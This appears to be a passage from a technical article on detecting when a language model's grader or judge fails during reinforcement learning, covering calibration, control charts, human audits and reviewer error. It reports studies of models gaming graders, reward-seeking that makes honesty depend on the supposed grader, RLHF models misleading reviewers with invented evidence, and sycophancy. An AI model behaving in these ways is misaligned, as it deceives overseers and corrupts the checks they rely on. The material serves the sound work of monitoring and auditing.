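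Retraining the same model from another random start gives a less independent judge than using a different model. Two judges that differed only in their random start had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. The higher correlation limits the value of borrowing the auxiliary discriminator from GAN research. A different type of model may not help either. Image networks of different designs shared a bias towards ImageNet classes, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all of one specialised decision model's confident errors.

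Some outside measures don't use a judge. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, trained a small model to predict a person's next remark in a conversation. The policy and the judge started from the same model, and the judge compared each prediction with the real remark. The judge's scores rose throughout training, but the policy became much worse at predicting what people had said. In the version that reasoned before answering, the average log-probability of the real remarks fell from −3.56 to −10.2.

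Log-probability can fall just because a model adopts a different style, so the researchers also asked two people to compare the model's remarks with real ones. The untrained model won 36.5 per cent of these comparisons, and the policies trained with the judge won none. Few tasks come with a record of what people said or did, but such a record can expose an error that all the judges on a panel share.

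Disagreement between judges is still a useful alarm. In *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026) compared several ways of detecting exploitation in 1,200 cases labelled by people. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real cases detected, and is 1 for a perfect detector. Disagreement among reward models had an F1 score of 0.687, compared with 0.534 for answer length alone. Tracking how well the judge's scores matched human ratings was hardly better than disagreement, at 0.694. All three methods made many mistakes, so a developer should treat an alarm as a reason to check the outputs.

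### Stale judges and leaks

Sarr's toy experiment showed that a frozen judge cannot drift, but it can still go out of date. Any labels used to update it must come from outside the training loop, or it will stop being an outside check.

A developer can update an old judge instead of training a new one from scratch. Singh and colleagues continued training their old judges on newer answers and compared them with judges trained only on those answers. For two of the three models, accuracy on newer answers differed by less than one percentage point. For the third, the updated judge was 3.3 points behind. They also found that most judges did worse on questions that had not appeared in their training, by up to 10.2 points, so a developer should measure a judge's accuracy on new questions. Keeping the previous version and scoring with both for a while can help distinguish a change in the judge from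 a change in the policy.

A judge can influence the final model without supplying a reward. Suppose a developer saves 20 checkpoints and releases the one that the held-out judge scores highest. If all 20 are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the winner's score will be about 3.7 points too high on average. This selection also favours checkpoints that exploit the judge's blind spots. The same problems arise when a developer changes the learning rate or rewrites the rubric after seeing the judge's scores.

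In *DRACO*, Gandhi and colleagues reported the average result of the last three checkpoints rather than choosing checkpoints by their performance on held-out tasks. A developer who needs to pick the best checkpoint can use one judge to choose it and another, unused until then, to measure how well it does.

### Policies that reason about graders

A held-out judge can expose a policy that has adapted to one grader, but it is less useful if the policy has learned to work out what graders in general will reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, calls this "reward-seeking" and defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model behaves like one that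 follows the developer's intentions.

To tell them apart, the researchers changed the beliefs of two copies of the model. They trained one on thousands of invented documents saying that a grader rewards completing the task and that company leaders want honesty, and the other on documents with the two preferences reversed. Both copies then attempted a programming task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing the task.

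The models were intermediate checkpoints from a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents say grader rewards completion | Documents say grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. The grader's supposed preferences also gained influence over harmless choices of programming style during training. The results changed much less when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and company leaders, so the late checkpoint had not simply become more responsive to whatever the documents said.

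The evidence comes from one training run, and the method needed a lot of adjustment. Models did not always recall the invented facts during a task, so a small difference would not prove that a model does not seek reward. The large differences are harder to dismiss, although training on the documents may have changed the models in other ways.

Reward-seeking weakens the held-out test because the policy may satisfy the judge for the same reason that it satisfies the grader. For example, the policy might answer honestly whenever a prompt looks like a test of honesty. The grader and the held-out judge would then both correctly give those answers high scores, and cross-scoring might show no large interaction. But the policy may behave differently when a prompt suggests that there is no grader, or that the grader rewards something else, and neither the grader nor the judge has scored those answers.

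The policy's written reasoning may not reveal collusion with the grader. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the internal activations of Claude Opus 4.8 showed signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading.

An exploit that works on many judges may not require such awareness. The Llama policy in the study by Liu and colleagues could have found its exploit by trial and error. A developer who sees high scores from both the grader and the held-out judge therefore also has to rule out that the two share a weakness and that the model behaves well only when it expects to be scored.

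If a policy stops being honest when it believes the grader rewards something else, adding more judges of the same test answers will not reveal the problem. The held-out judge should instead score answers to prompts that resemble ordinary use and give no sign of a test. Repeating the belief experiment at several checkpoints would be a more direct check.

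## Tracking the grader's calibration during training

A held-out judge may share the grader's mistakes, but a developer with a few hundred trusted labels can measure those mistakes directly. Many graders give each output a score between 0 and 1, which can be read as the probability that the output is good. *SWE-RM* (2025), which describes a reward model for software engineering, gives the usual test of calibration. The grader is calibrated if 70 per cent of the outputs it scores at 0.7 are good, and likewise for every other score.

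### Calculating calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts outputs into bins by score. For each bin, it takes the distance between the average score and the share of outputs that are good, then averages these distances, giving more weight to fuller bins:

ECE = sum over bins of (outputs in bin / all outputs) × |average score − share good|

The Brier score is the average of (score − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a good output and 0 for a bad one. Lower is better for both measures. The invented figures below describe 100 labelled outputs from the policy at each of two checkpoints.

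| Grader's score | Early outputs | Of which good | Late outputs | Of which good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 45 (90%) | 80 | 52 (65%) |
| 0.5 | 30 | 15 (50%) | 15 | 6 (40%) |
| 0.1 | 20 | 4 (20%) | 5 | 1 (20%) |

Early on, only the lowest bin is miscalibrated, so the ECE is 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02. Later it is 0.80 × 0.25 + 0.15 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.22. For the Brier score, a good output scored at 0.9 adds 0.01 and a bad one adds 0.81. The average Brier score over all 100 outputs rises from 0.154 to 0.278. Over the same period, the grader's average score rises from 0.62 to 0.80, while the share of good outputs falls from 64 to 59 per cent.

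A grader can have a low ECE without being useful. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* points out that a grader that gives every output the same score has an ECE of zero if that score matches the overall share of good outputs. At the late checkpoint, a constant score of 0.59 would have a Brier score of 0.242. The real grader's Brier score is 0.278, so its scores have become less accurate than a constant score.

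The Brier score also depends on the policy, so it needs a comparison of this kind at every checkpoint. If a is the share of good outputs, the best constant guess is a, and its Brier score is a(1 − a). This score falls from 0.25 to 0.09 as the policy's accuracy rises from 50 to 90 per cent, even if the grader does not improve.

Calibration can also get worse even if the grader treats good and bad outputs as before. Suppose it passes 90 per cent of good outputs and 20 per cent of bad ones. When 80 per cent of outputs are good, a pass is correct 95 per cent of the time. If the developer switches to harder prompts and only 30 per cent of outputs are good, a pass is correct 66 per cent of the time. A grader that gave every pass a confidence of 0.9 would go from slightly underconfident to badly overconfident. The true-accept and false-accept rates do not depend on the proportion of good outputs,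 so a developer should record them too, perhaps with the Matthews correlation coefficient that Kenton and colleagues used.

Poor calibration does not necessarily harm the policy. *SWE-RM* argues that calibration error distorts training updates, but GRPO cancels any error that is the same for every answer in a group.

### The anchor set and fresh outputs

A developer needs to measure the grader at each checkpoint on both the anchor set and a newly labelled sample of the current policy's outputs. Li (2026) points out in *Who Drifted* that only a change in the grader can alter its agreement with the human labels on the anchor set.

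However, a grader can change in ways that barely affect its results on the anchor set. Suppose the anchor set contains 200 harmful answers from the start of training, of which 7 per cent carry a warning. By the end of training, 90 per cent of the policy's harmful answers carry one. Two graders each pass 5 per cent of the harmful answers that have no warning. A fixed grader passes 95 per cent of those that have one throughout training, while a learning grader passes 50 per cent of them at the start and 95 per cent at the end. Their false-accept rates are as follows.

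| Grader | Anchor set, start | Anchor set, end | Fresh outputs, start | Fresh outputs, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 11% | 11% | 11% | 86% |
| Learning | 8% | 11% | 8% | 86% |

The learning grader now has a serious blind spot, but only about six of its 200 anchor verdicts have changed. A developer could easily dismiss that as noise and conclude that the policy alone was responsible.

Cross-scoring with saved checkpoints can answer this question. The fixed grader's early checkpoint would pass 86 per cent of the policy's late harmful answers, and the learning grader's early checkpoint would pass about 46 per cent. Adding some of these late answers to the anchor set would also make later changes easier to see.

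| Accuracy on anchor set | Accuracy on fresh outputs | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | No sign of a problem on the kinds of output tested |
| Steady | Worse | The policy now writes outputs that the grader judges badly, or the grader has changed only on kinds of output missing from the anchor set |
| Worse | Worse | The grader has changed and its errors affect current training, as in silent collusion |
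| Worse | Steady | The grader has become worse at judging old outputs but not current ones |

A single number is a poor summary of how the grader's scores on the anchor set change. Shan and Shao propose measuring drift as one minus the correlation between the grader's current and initial scores, though nobody has yet validated this measure. It would stay at zero if the grader added 0.1 to every score. The average score would reveal that change but miss others. When Li replaced one Gemini judge with a newer version, the average correctness score moved by only 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the two versions gave the same score to just 70 per cent of answers. A developer should therefore keep every anchor verdict and look at which ones change.

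### A grader that stayed calibrated

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* measured calibration on the policy's own outputs throughout training. Its grader, a model with about 26 billion parameters, estimated the probability that a mathematical answer was correct. The researchers adjusted these probabilities using 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, then froze the grader. They trained the policy, Qwen3-1.7B, for 100 steps and checked all 25,600 of its answers against an answer key.

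For comparison, another run used a judge with the same underlying model, prompt and adjustment. The judge took its probabilities from the model's ordinary next-word predictions.

| Measure on the policy's outputs | Decision model | Comparison judge |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Brier score | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| Score-truth gap during training | −0.04 to −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.13 |

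The calibration errors and Brier scores pool all 100 steps, so they could hide a gradual decline. The researchers tracked the score-truth gap over time and it stayed flat, which is better evidence of stability. Both graders were slightly too cautious, and neither began to overrate the policy.

Since the grader was frozen, the experiment shows that a grader can stay calibrated while the policy changes, but not that it can do so when the two are trained together. The evidence is also limited to one run per grader, on mathematics only. The policy trained with the better-calibrated grader scored 76.8 per cent on a test of 500 problems, compared with 75.5 per cent for the policy trained with the comparison judge, but that difference is within the noise.

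The same grader was less well calibrated on 1,758 problems that the policy usually failed. It gave answers an average 28 per cent probability of being correct, but only 17 per cent were. The researchers had adjusted the grader on problems of mixed difficulty, so it was overconfident when a larger share of the answers were wrong. A developer who looked only at this overconfidence might have suspected that the policy was learning to exploit the grader. It was not, since the share of wrong answers the grader accepted stayed at 9 to 10 per cent throughout training.

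### Stronger models make less visible mistakes

A grader's false-accept rate can change even when the grader is fixed. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that one verifier's true-negative rate, the share of bad answers it rejects, fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the generator grew stronger. Its false-accept rate therefore rose from 32 to 83 per cent.

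The figures come from *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which did not train any models but had 15 existing ones solve problems and judge one another's solutions. The verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68 per cent of wrong mathematical solutions by Llama-3.1-8B and 17 per cent of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The drop is therefore a difference between two separate generators, not a change between early and late checkpoints of one policy.

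Zhou and colleagues found the same tendency with nearly all their verifiers. Weaker models often contradicted themselves, which made their errors easy to spot, while stronger models tended to make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it. The size of this particular fall may also be partly due to the verifier and the stronger generator both being Qwen models, since related models tend to share errors.

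If a policy in training improves in the same way, the grader will accept a growing share of the policy's mistakes, even without collusion or deliberate exploitation. Suppose the policy's accuracy rises from 50 to 80 per cent while the grader's false-accept rate rises from 32 to 83 per cent. Out of every 100 answers, the grader passes 16 wrong ones at first and about 17 later. The policy makes far fewer errors by then, but the grader rejects only about 3 of the 20 that remain.

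Gupta and Joshi note that researchers have not directly measured this effect during reinforcement learning. They do describe a training run in which the reward became less accurate. The policy's most common answer to each question was treated as correct, so the standard changed along with the policy. The share of correct rewards fell from about 80 to 48 per cent within about 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising. They recommend measuring false accepts and false rejects on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training.

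### Critics that overestimate value

Researchers who train agents in simulated worlds found a similar problem in "actor-critic" methods. The critic predicts the total future reward that an action will bring, and the actor, which is the policy, learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly. The critic learns partly from the actor's experience and partly from its own predictions about later steps, much as a grader might learn from its own verdicts.

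Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, tested a widely used actor-critic method on two simulated robots, one that hops and one that walks. At intervals during training, they averaged the critic's predictions over 10,000 situations. They then ran the current policy for 1,000 episodes and averaged the reward it collected, counting later rewards for less, as the critic does. The critic's predictions were clearly too high. The difference between the two averages is a score-truth gap, where the truth is the reward collected in the simulator.

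Overestimation can arise even if the critic's errors average zero. Suppose two actions are each worth 10, and the critic independently rates each at 9 or 11 with equal probability. If the actor picks the action with the higher rating, that rating will be 11 three times out of four, so it will average 10.5 although the action is worth 10. Fujimoto and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which the critic overrates a poor action, the actor chooses it more often, and the error persists.

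Fujimoto and colleagues' remedy is to train two critics and use the lower prediction as the target for further learning. In the example, if a second critic makes independent errors of the same size, the lower rating of the chosen action averages 9.75. The method can therefore underestimate value. The researchers consider this much less harmful than overestimation because the actor avoids underrated actions instead of repeating them. *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021) examined this underestimation and proposed a correction.

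Taking the lower of two graders' scores could similarly limit how much a language model exploits its grader, but only where the graders err on different outputs. Even the two critics were not fully independent, because they learned from the same stored experience.

### Signals that need no labels

Labels are expensive, so developers also watch quantities that the training loop already records. Each can change because the policy and grader share errors or for harmless reasons.

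| Signal | Possible sign of shared errors | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | Rises | The policy has improved |
| Variation in scores for the same prompt | Falls | The prompt is now easy, or is still too hard |
| Diversity of outputs | Falls | The policy has settled on a method that works |
| Length of outputs | Rises | Longer reasoning gives better answers |

Two of these explanations applied in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*. In 57 per cent of groups, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, so even a perfect grader would have given them equal scores. Average answer length on the test problems rose from 837 tokens to about 1,050. It rose just as much when the answer key set the reward, so the extra length was not a trick that worked only on the grader.

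These signals also overlap. If the grader only passes or fails outputs and the acceptance rate is S, the variance of its scores is S(1 − S). When acceptance rises from 60 to 95 per cent, the variance must fall from 0.24 to about 0.05, so the two changes count as one piece of evidence.

Diversity is hard to interpret, whether it rises or falls. Gupta and Joshi advise against using entropy, a common measure of diversity, as a sign that training is healthy. But a loss of diversity can do damage that doesn't show up in average accuracy. They cite a study in which three models trained on their own majority answers lost the ability to solve 21.6 per cent of problems and learned to solve only 0.7 per cent. Accuracy on a single attempt stayed level or rose, presumably because the models became more reliable on the problems they could still solve.

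A sudden change in any of these signals is a good reason to label a fresh sample.

### Deciding when a change is real

Measurements vary by chance, so a developer who checks often enough will eventually see an apparent problem. If each check has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, 20 independent checks have a 64 per cent chance of at least one.

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart looks for small changes that persist. At each checkpoint, the developer calculates how many standard deviations the new reading lies above its normal level, calls this y, and updates a running total:

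new total = max(0, old total + y − k)

An alarm sounds when the total exceeds a limit h. Common settings are k = 0.5 and h = 5. A second total, calculated the same way, is used to detect decreases.

If the grader normally accepts 10 per cent of bad outputs and each fresh sample includes 100 bad outputs, chance alone gives the measured false-accept rate a standard deviation of 3 percentage points.

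| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-accept rate | 11% | 9% | 14% | 13% | 15% | 12% | 16% | 15% |
| Running total | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 1.33 | 2.50 | 2.67 | 4.17 | 5.33 |

The alarm goes off at the eighth checkpoint, although no single reading comes near 19 per cent, which is three standard deviations above normal and the usual limit on a simpler chart.

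With these settings, the chart gives a false alarm every 465 checks on average and takes 10.4 to detect a lasting shift of one standard deviation, according to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online textbook on quality control. The simpler chart gives a false alarm every 370 checks and takes 43.9 to detect the same shift.

A delay of ten checks is still half of a run with 20 checkpoints. If the shift is present from the beginning, starting the total at 2.5 instead of 0 cuts the delay to 6.35 checks and makes false alarms only slightly more common, at one in 430 checks. Using 400 labeled bad outputs per sample halves the standard deviation, so a rise of 3 percentage points becomes a shift of two standard deviations, which the ordinary chart detects in about four checks.

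These averages assume that the developer knows the normal level and spread of the readings, and that the readings are independent and follow a bell curve. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) warns that such assumptions are often impractical for language model outputs.

Li uses a method with weaker assumptions, called an e-process, which works like a series of bets. The monitor starts with a stake of 1 and bets at each anchor check that the judge's distance from the human labels has changed. If the judge has not changed, the bets make no profit on average, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 100 is at most 1 per cent. Li ran ten series, one for each direction of change in each of five scoring criteria, so the chance of any false alarm was at most 10 per cent however long the monitoring lasted.

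In tests where the judge did not change, this method gave a false alarm in 3 per cent of runs. An ordinary significance test, repeated after every new anchor score, did so in 75 per cent. When Li switched to the slightly more lenient Gemini version, the e-process detected the change in nearly all runs, but typically only after about 100 anchor checks. With a quarter as many anchors, checked a quarter as often, it detected the change in only 7 per cent of runs. Li replaced the judge abruptly, and a grader that drifts gradually during training could take longer to detect.

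### A rare class of harmful outputs

All these measures can look good while the grader fails completely on a small class of outputs. Suppose it gives each of 10,000 answers a 0.95 probability of being safe, and 9,500 are safe, so its ECE is zero. Suppose also that 100 of the 500 unsafe answers open with a warning and then give instructions for a serious crime. The grader's calibration error on those 100 answers is 0.95, because none of them are safe.

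The problem would barely affect the Brier score. If the grader learned to give all 100 of these answers a score of 0, its Brier score would improve only from about 0.048 to 0.038. An alarm based on the average could easily miss a worsening of the same size.

Li found this kind of dilution when monitoring a drop in quality confined to one topic. A monitor that tracked each topic separately detected a mild version of the drop, but one that pooled all topics never did, even when the stronger judge checked 30 per cent of outputs. Calibration also varied by subject in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*. Before any adjustment, answers that the grader scored above 0.9 were correct 94 per cent of the time on a broad knowledge test, but only 74 per cent on programming problems.

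A developer should therefore calculate calibration and false-accept rates separately for each kind of serious harm. A random sample of 200 answers from the example would contain only about two from the dangerous class, so the developer would have to find more of them to label.

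## Human audits of sampled outputs

For most open-ended requests, trusted labels have to come from people. In a human audit, reviewers read a sample of the policy's outputs and decide which are bad. They can read only a tiny share of the outputs, so an audit's value depends on how the developer chooses the sample and how many bad outputs the reviewers miss.

### What a clean sample proves

If a share r of outputs is bad, the chance that n random checks find no bad output is

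(1 − r)ⁿ

If the failure rate is 1 per cent, 300 random checks will find no failures about 5 per cent of the time. A developer who checks 300 random outputs and finds no failures can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. For other sample sizes with no failures found, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of checks.

A rate just under that bound can still mean a lot of harm. At 0.9 per cent, a model that answers a million requests a day would give 9,000 bad answers. Larger audits can also miss lower rates. If 0.5 per cent of outputs are bad, an audit of 500 random outputs has an 8 per cent chance of finding no bad ones, and reducing that chance to 5 per cent takes about 600 checks.

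During joint training, the failure rate can also change from one checkpoint to the next. Suppose a developer checks 20 outputs at each of 15 checkpoints and finds no failures. With no failures in 300 checks, the average failure rate over the run is probably below about 1 per cent. But the final policy may be worse than the average, and the 20 checks at the last checkpoint show only that its failure rate is probably below about 14 per cent.

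### Checking the most suspicious outputs

A developer who knows where failures are likely needs far fewer checks to find one. Suppose 0.5 per cent of all outputs are failures, and 80 per cent of those failures fall within a group containing 5 per cent of outputs. The failure rate within that group is 0.8 × 0.5% / 5% = 8 per cent. If the developer checks 60 random outputs from the group, the chance of finding no failures is less than 1 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for 60 random outputs from the whole set.

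High-scoring outputs are a good place for auditors to start, because training reinforces them and a spreading exploit will be among them. Selecting by score helps less once the grader passes nearly everything. Auditors can then narrow the search to outputs that a held-out judge rejects or that only the newest version of the grader accepts.

Neither approach singles out failures that every judge accepts. To find those, a developer can look for kinds of output that were rare early in training, such as a new format or a stock phrase. The formulaic endings that Rentschler and Roberts saw before their model's accuracy collapsed would have stood out in such a search. Many new kinds of output will be harmless, but the search does not depend on any judge's opinion.

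A targeted sample contains more failures than a typical one, so the developer has to reweight the results to estimate the overall failure rate. The invented figures below describe an audit of 10,000 outputs.

| Group | Outputs | Checked at random | Found bad | Estimated bad in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 500 | 60 | 5 | 42 |
| All others | 9,500 | 240 | 0 | 0 |

Reviewers found 5 bad outputs in 300 checks, or 1.7 per cent, but the estimate for the whole collection is 42 in 10,000, or 0.4 per cent, because reviewers checked a larger share of the suspicious outputs than of the others. Weighting each checked output by one divided by its chance of selection gives the same estimate. A suspicious output then counts for about 8 outputs and any other for about 40.

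This estimate is unbiased but uncertain. The 240 clean checks are compatible with a failure rate of up to 1.2 per cent among the other outputs, which would mean almost 120 more failures.

The signal used to form the groups doesn't have to be reliable. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) grouped models' answers by self-reported confidence, which was often much too high. They simulated thousands of partial audits on benchmark questions with known answers. GPT-5.5's accuracy on one benchmark was 80.5 per cent, and the reweighted estimates had almost no bias.

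Precision depended on how the checks were divided among the confidence groups. With 200 checks split equally, the typical error was 4.6 percentage points. Splitting them in proportion to group size reduced it to 2.5 points, because fewer checks went to very small groups. Concentrating checks on a small suspicious group can therefore give a poor estimate of the overall failure rate, although it is a good way to find failures.

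Reviewers may also want to adjust the plan during the audit, taking more outputs from wherever they last found a failure. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) study a similar problem in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, where a platform uses earlier votes to choose which pair of models people compare next. Their method weights each vote by the inverse of the probability of choosing that pair at that moment. They prove that some random sampling must continue as long as the automatic judge is imperfect. The same reasoning applies to an audit, because a developer who stops sampling outputs that look safe cannot discover if they have become unsafe.

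### Combining human labels with grader scores

A developer with 200 human labels usually has the grader's scores for many thousands of other outputs. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023, uses both. In its simplest form,

share of good outputs ≈ average grader score on unlabelled outputs + average of (human label − grader score) on labelled outputs

where a label is 1 for a good output and 0 for a bad one. The second term is the score-truth gap with its sign reversed, so the method subtracts the measured gap from the average score.

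Suppose the grader passes 94 per cent of 100,000 unlabelled outputs. In a random sample of 200 others, it passes 92 per cent and reviewers approve 53 per cent, a gap of 39 points. Subtracting that gap from 94 gives an estimate that reviewers would approve 55 per cent of outputs overall. The reviewers' labels alone would give 53 per cent, but the sample happened to include a slightly higher share of outputs that the grader rejects than the larger set did.

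*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a more general version that multiplies the grader's scores by a weight λ in both terms. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the grader is biased. With a suitable λ, it is at least as precise as an estimate from the labels alone, because setting λ to zero ignores the grader.

The gain in precision depends on how closely the grader's verdicts correlate with the truth. With plenty of unlabelled outputs and the best λ, the variance of the estimate is 1 − MCC² times the variance from labels alone, where MCC is the Matthews correlation coefficient. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers to risky requests, the MCC starts at 0.79, so 300 labels combined with the grader's scores give about the same precision as 800 labels alone. By the late checkpoint the MCC is 0, and the grader's scores no longer improve precision.

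Using a model to judge open-ended answers may save few human labels, even before any drift. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences in 68.3 per cent of 39,716 comparisons between answers. If each side wins about half the comparisons, the correlation between the model's judgments and the human ones is 0.37, which would save about 13 per cent of the labels.

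The correction that Lee and colleagues recommend instead uses the labels to estimate the grader's true-accept and false-accept rates. The table shows approximate 95 per cent margins of error for the policy's accuracy under three uses of 200 labels, assuming unlimited grader scores. It covers the two graders in the theory section's first example. The sound grader passes 90 per cent of good outputs and 20 per cent of bad ones, while the lenient grader passes 98 per cent of good outputs and 90 per cent of bad ones.

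| Use of 200 human labels | Sound grader | Lenient grader |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | ±6.4 points | ±6.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best λ | ±4.6 points | ±6.8 points |
| Correction with estimated accept rates | ±6.8 points | ±38 points |

The correction does slightly worse than the labels alone with the sound grader and is useless with the lenient one. Choi and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models. They had eight models check one another's answers on MMLU-Pro and calculated how many human labels the correction would need. The correction would need fewer than a direct audit for only 6 of the 56 pairs, and for none on a benchmark that includes images.

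A judge's accuracy was a poor guide to its usefulness. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84 per cent of GPT-5.5's answers, but correcting its verdicts would take four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. GPT-5.5 was right about 81 per cent of the time, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been nearly as accurate.

Lee and colleagues point out that their correction remains unbiased as long as the grader's accept rates for good and bad outputs don't change, whereas prediction-powered inference can become biased if the labelled outputs contain a different mixture of good and bad from the rest. Joint training can change those accept rates, so both methods need fresh labels throughout the run.

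No formula can correct for a kind of failure that is missing from the human-labelled sample. If 0.5 per cent of outputs are harmful and the grader passes all of them, there is a 22 per cent chance that a random sample of 300 outputs will include no harmful ones.

### How often reviewers miss bad outputs

These calculations assume that reviewers recognise a bad output when they read it. The best-known evidence against this assumption is two years old and has attracted serious criticism. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes wrong answers more convincing.

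The researchers trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. They tried two reward models for the stories, one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests, because reviewers in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own.

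Wen and colleagues then recruited 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes for each question, and 10 programming students, who had ten minutes for each program. They drew 250 questions from each task and did not tell reviewers whether the model had produced an answer before or after training. The table shows how often reviewers accepted wrong answers, using only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

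| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Reviewers' approval of all answers rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. They spent as much time on the trained models' answers as on the earlier models', so carelessness does not explain their errors. The trained story model invented more convincing evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the reviewers' own tests. One such program passed 26.8 per cent of the official tests, compared with 58.3 per cent for the earlier model's program, which was easier to identify as wrong.

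In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examine the code and argue that faults in the training set-up explain much of the result. The reward models never saw the stories. The policy saw only the opening of each one, which in about 87 per cent of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. The model therefore could not learn to answer correctly and had little to learn except how to sound convincing.

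Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general reward model with a newer model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, and the reward hacking disappeared. In another run, they kept their other changes but again cut the stories short for the policy and hid them from the reward model. The reward hacking did not return, but accuracy stayed close to chance. Access to the story therefore accounts for most of the gain in accuracy.

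In their critique, Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. They found milder faults in the programming task, where the training code cut off about a third of the problems. They also accept that RLHF could teach models to mislead people. Wen and colleagues reply in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the LessWrong version of the critique. They say that cutting off long inputs is common in training software, and that they hid the stories from the reward model to imitate reviewers who have no time to read them.

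The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. The dispute is about why the models wrote convincing wrong answers, which matters less for planning an audit because reviewers accepted those answers either way. Even before RLHF, reviewers accepted 30 to 47 per cent of wrong answers. Time limits probably contributed to these mistakes, as they may have in OpenAI's prover-verifier study, which allowed 45 seconds per solution.

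### Adjusting the bounds for missed failures

If reviewers miss a share m of bad outputs, each random check finds a failure with probability r × (1 − m) instead of r. The bound from a clean sample therefore grows by a factor of 1/(1 − m). The table shows the earlier examples recalculated with three of the miss rates that Wen and colleagues measured.

| Share of bad outputs that reviewers miss | Bound after 300 clean checks | Chance that 500 random checks find nothing (true rate 0.5%) | Chance that 60 targeted checks find nothing (group rate 8%) |
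|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 8% | 0.7% |
| 29.6% | 1.4% | 17% | 3% |
| 47.9% | 1.9% | 27% | 8% |
| 70.2% | 3.3% | 47% | 24% |

At the highest miss rate, a developer would need about 1,000 checks that find no failures to conclude that the failure rate is at most 1 per cent. Giving reviewers more time, or tools to run code and look up sources, may cost less than tripling the sample. A second reviewer with the same time limit may help little, since both could miss the same convincing mistakes.

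To estimate the miss rate, a developer can mix known failures into the reviewers' queue. If the reviewers miss 15 out of 50, the measured rate is 30 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be between 19 and 44 per cent. It is cautious to assume 44 per cent, which raises the upper bound on the failure rate after 300 clean checks to 1.8 per cent.

The planted failures also have to be as convincing as the policy's own. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activations. It had been almost perfect at recognising flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance on programs from the study's RLHF model. Reviewers might likewise catch planted mistakes easily and miss those produced by training. Recent failures confirmed by slow, expert review make better test cases.

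Reviewers can also reject good outputs, which matters most when failures are rare. Suppose 5 outputs in 1,000 are bad, and reviewers catch 3 of them but also flag 5 per cent of the good ones. They flag about 53 outputs, of which about 50 are good. A more careful second review of every flagged output takes little extra work and removes most of these false alarms, but it cannot find the 2 bad outputs that nobody flagged.

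### Doubts about GPT-4o

A correct warning from reviewers has no effect if the developer gives it too little weight. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later.

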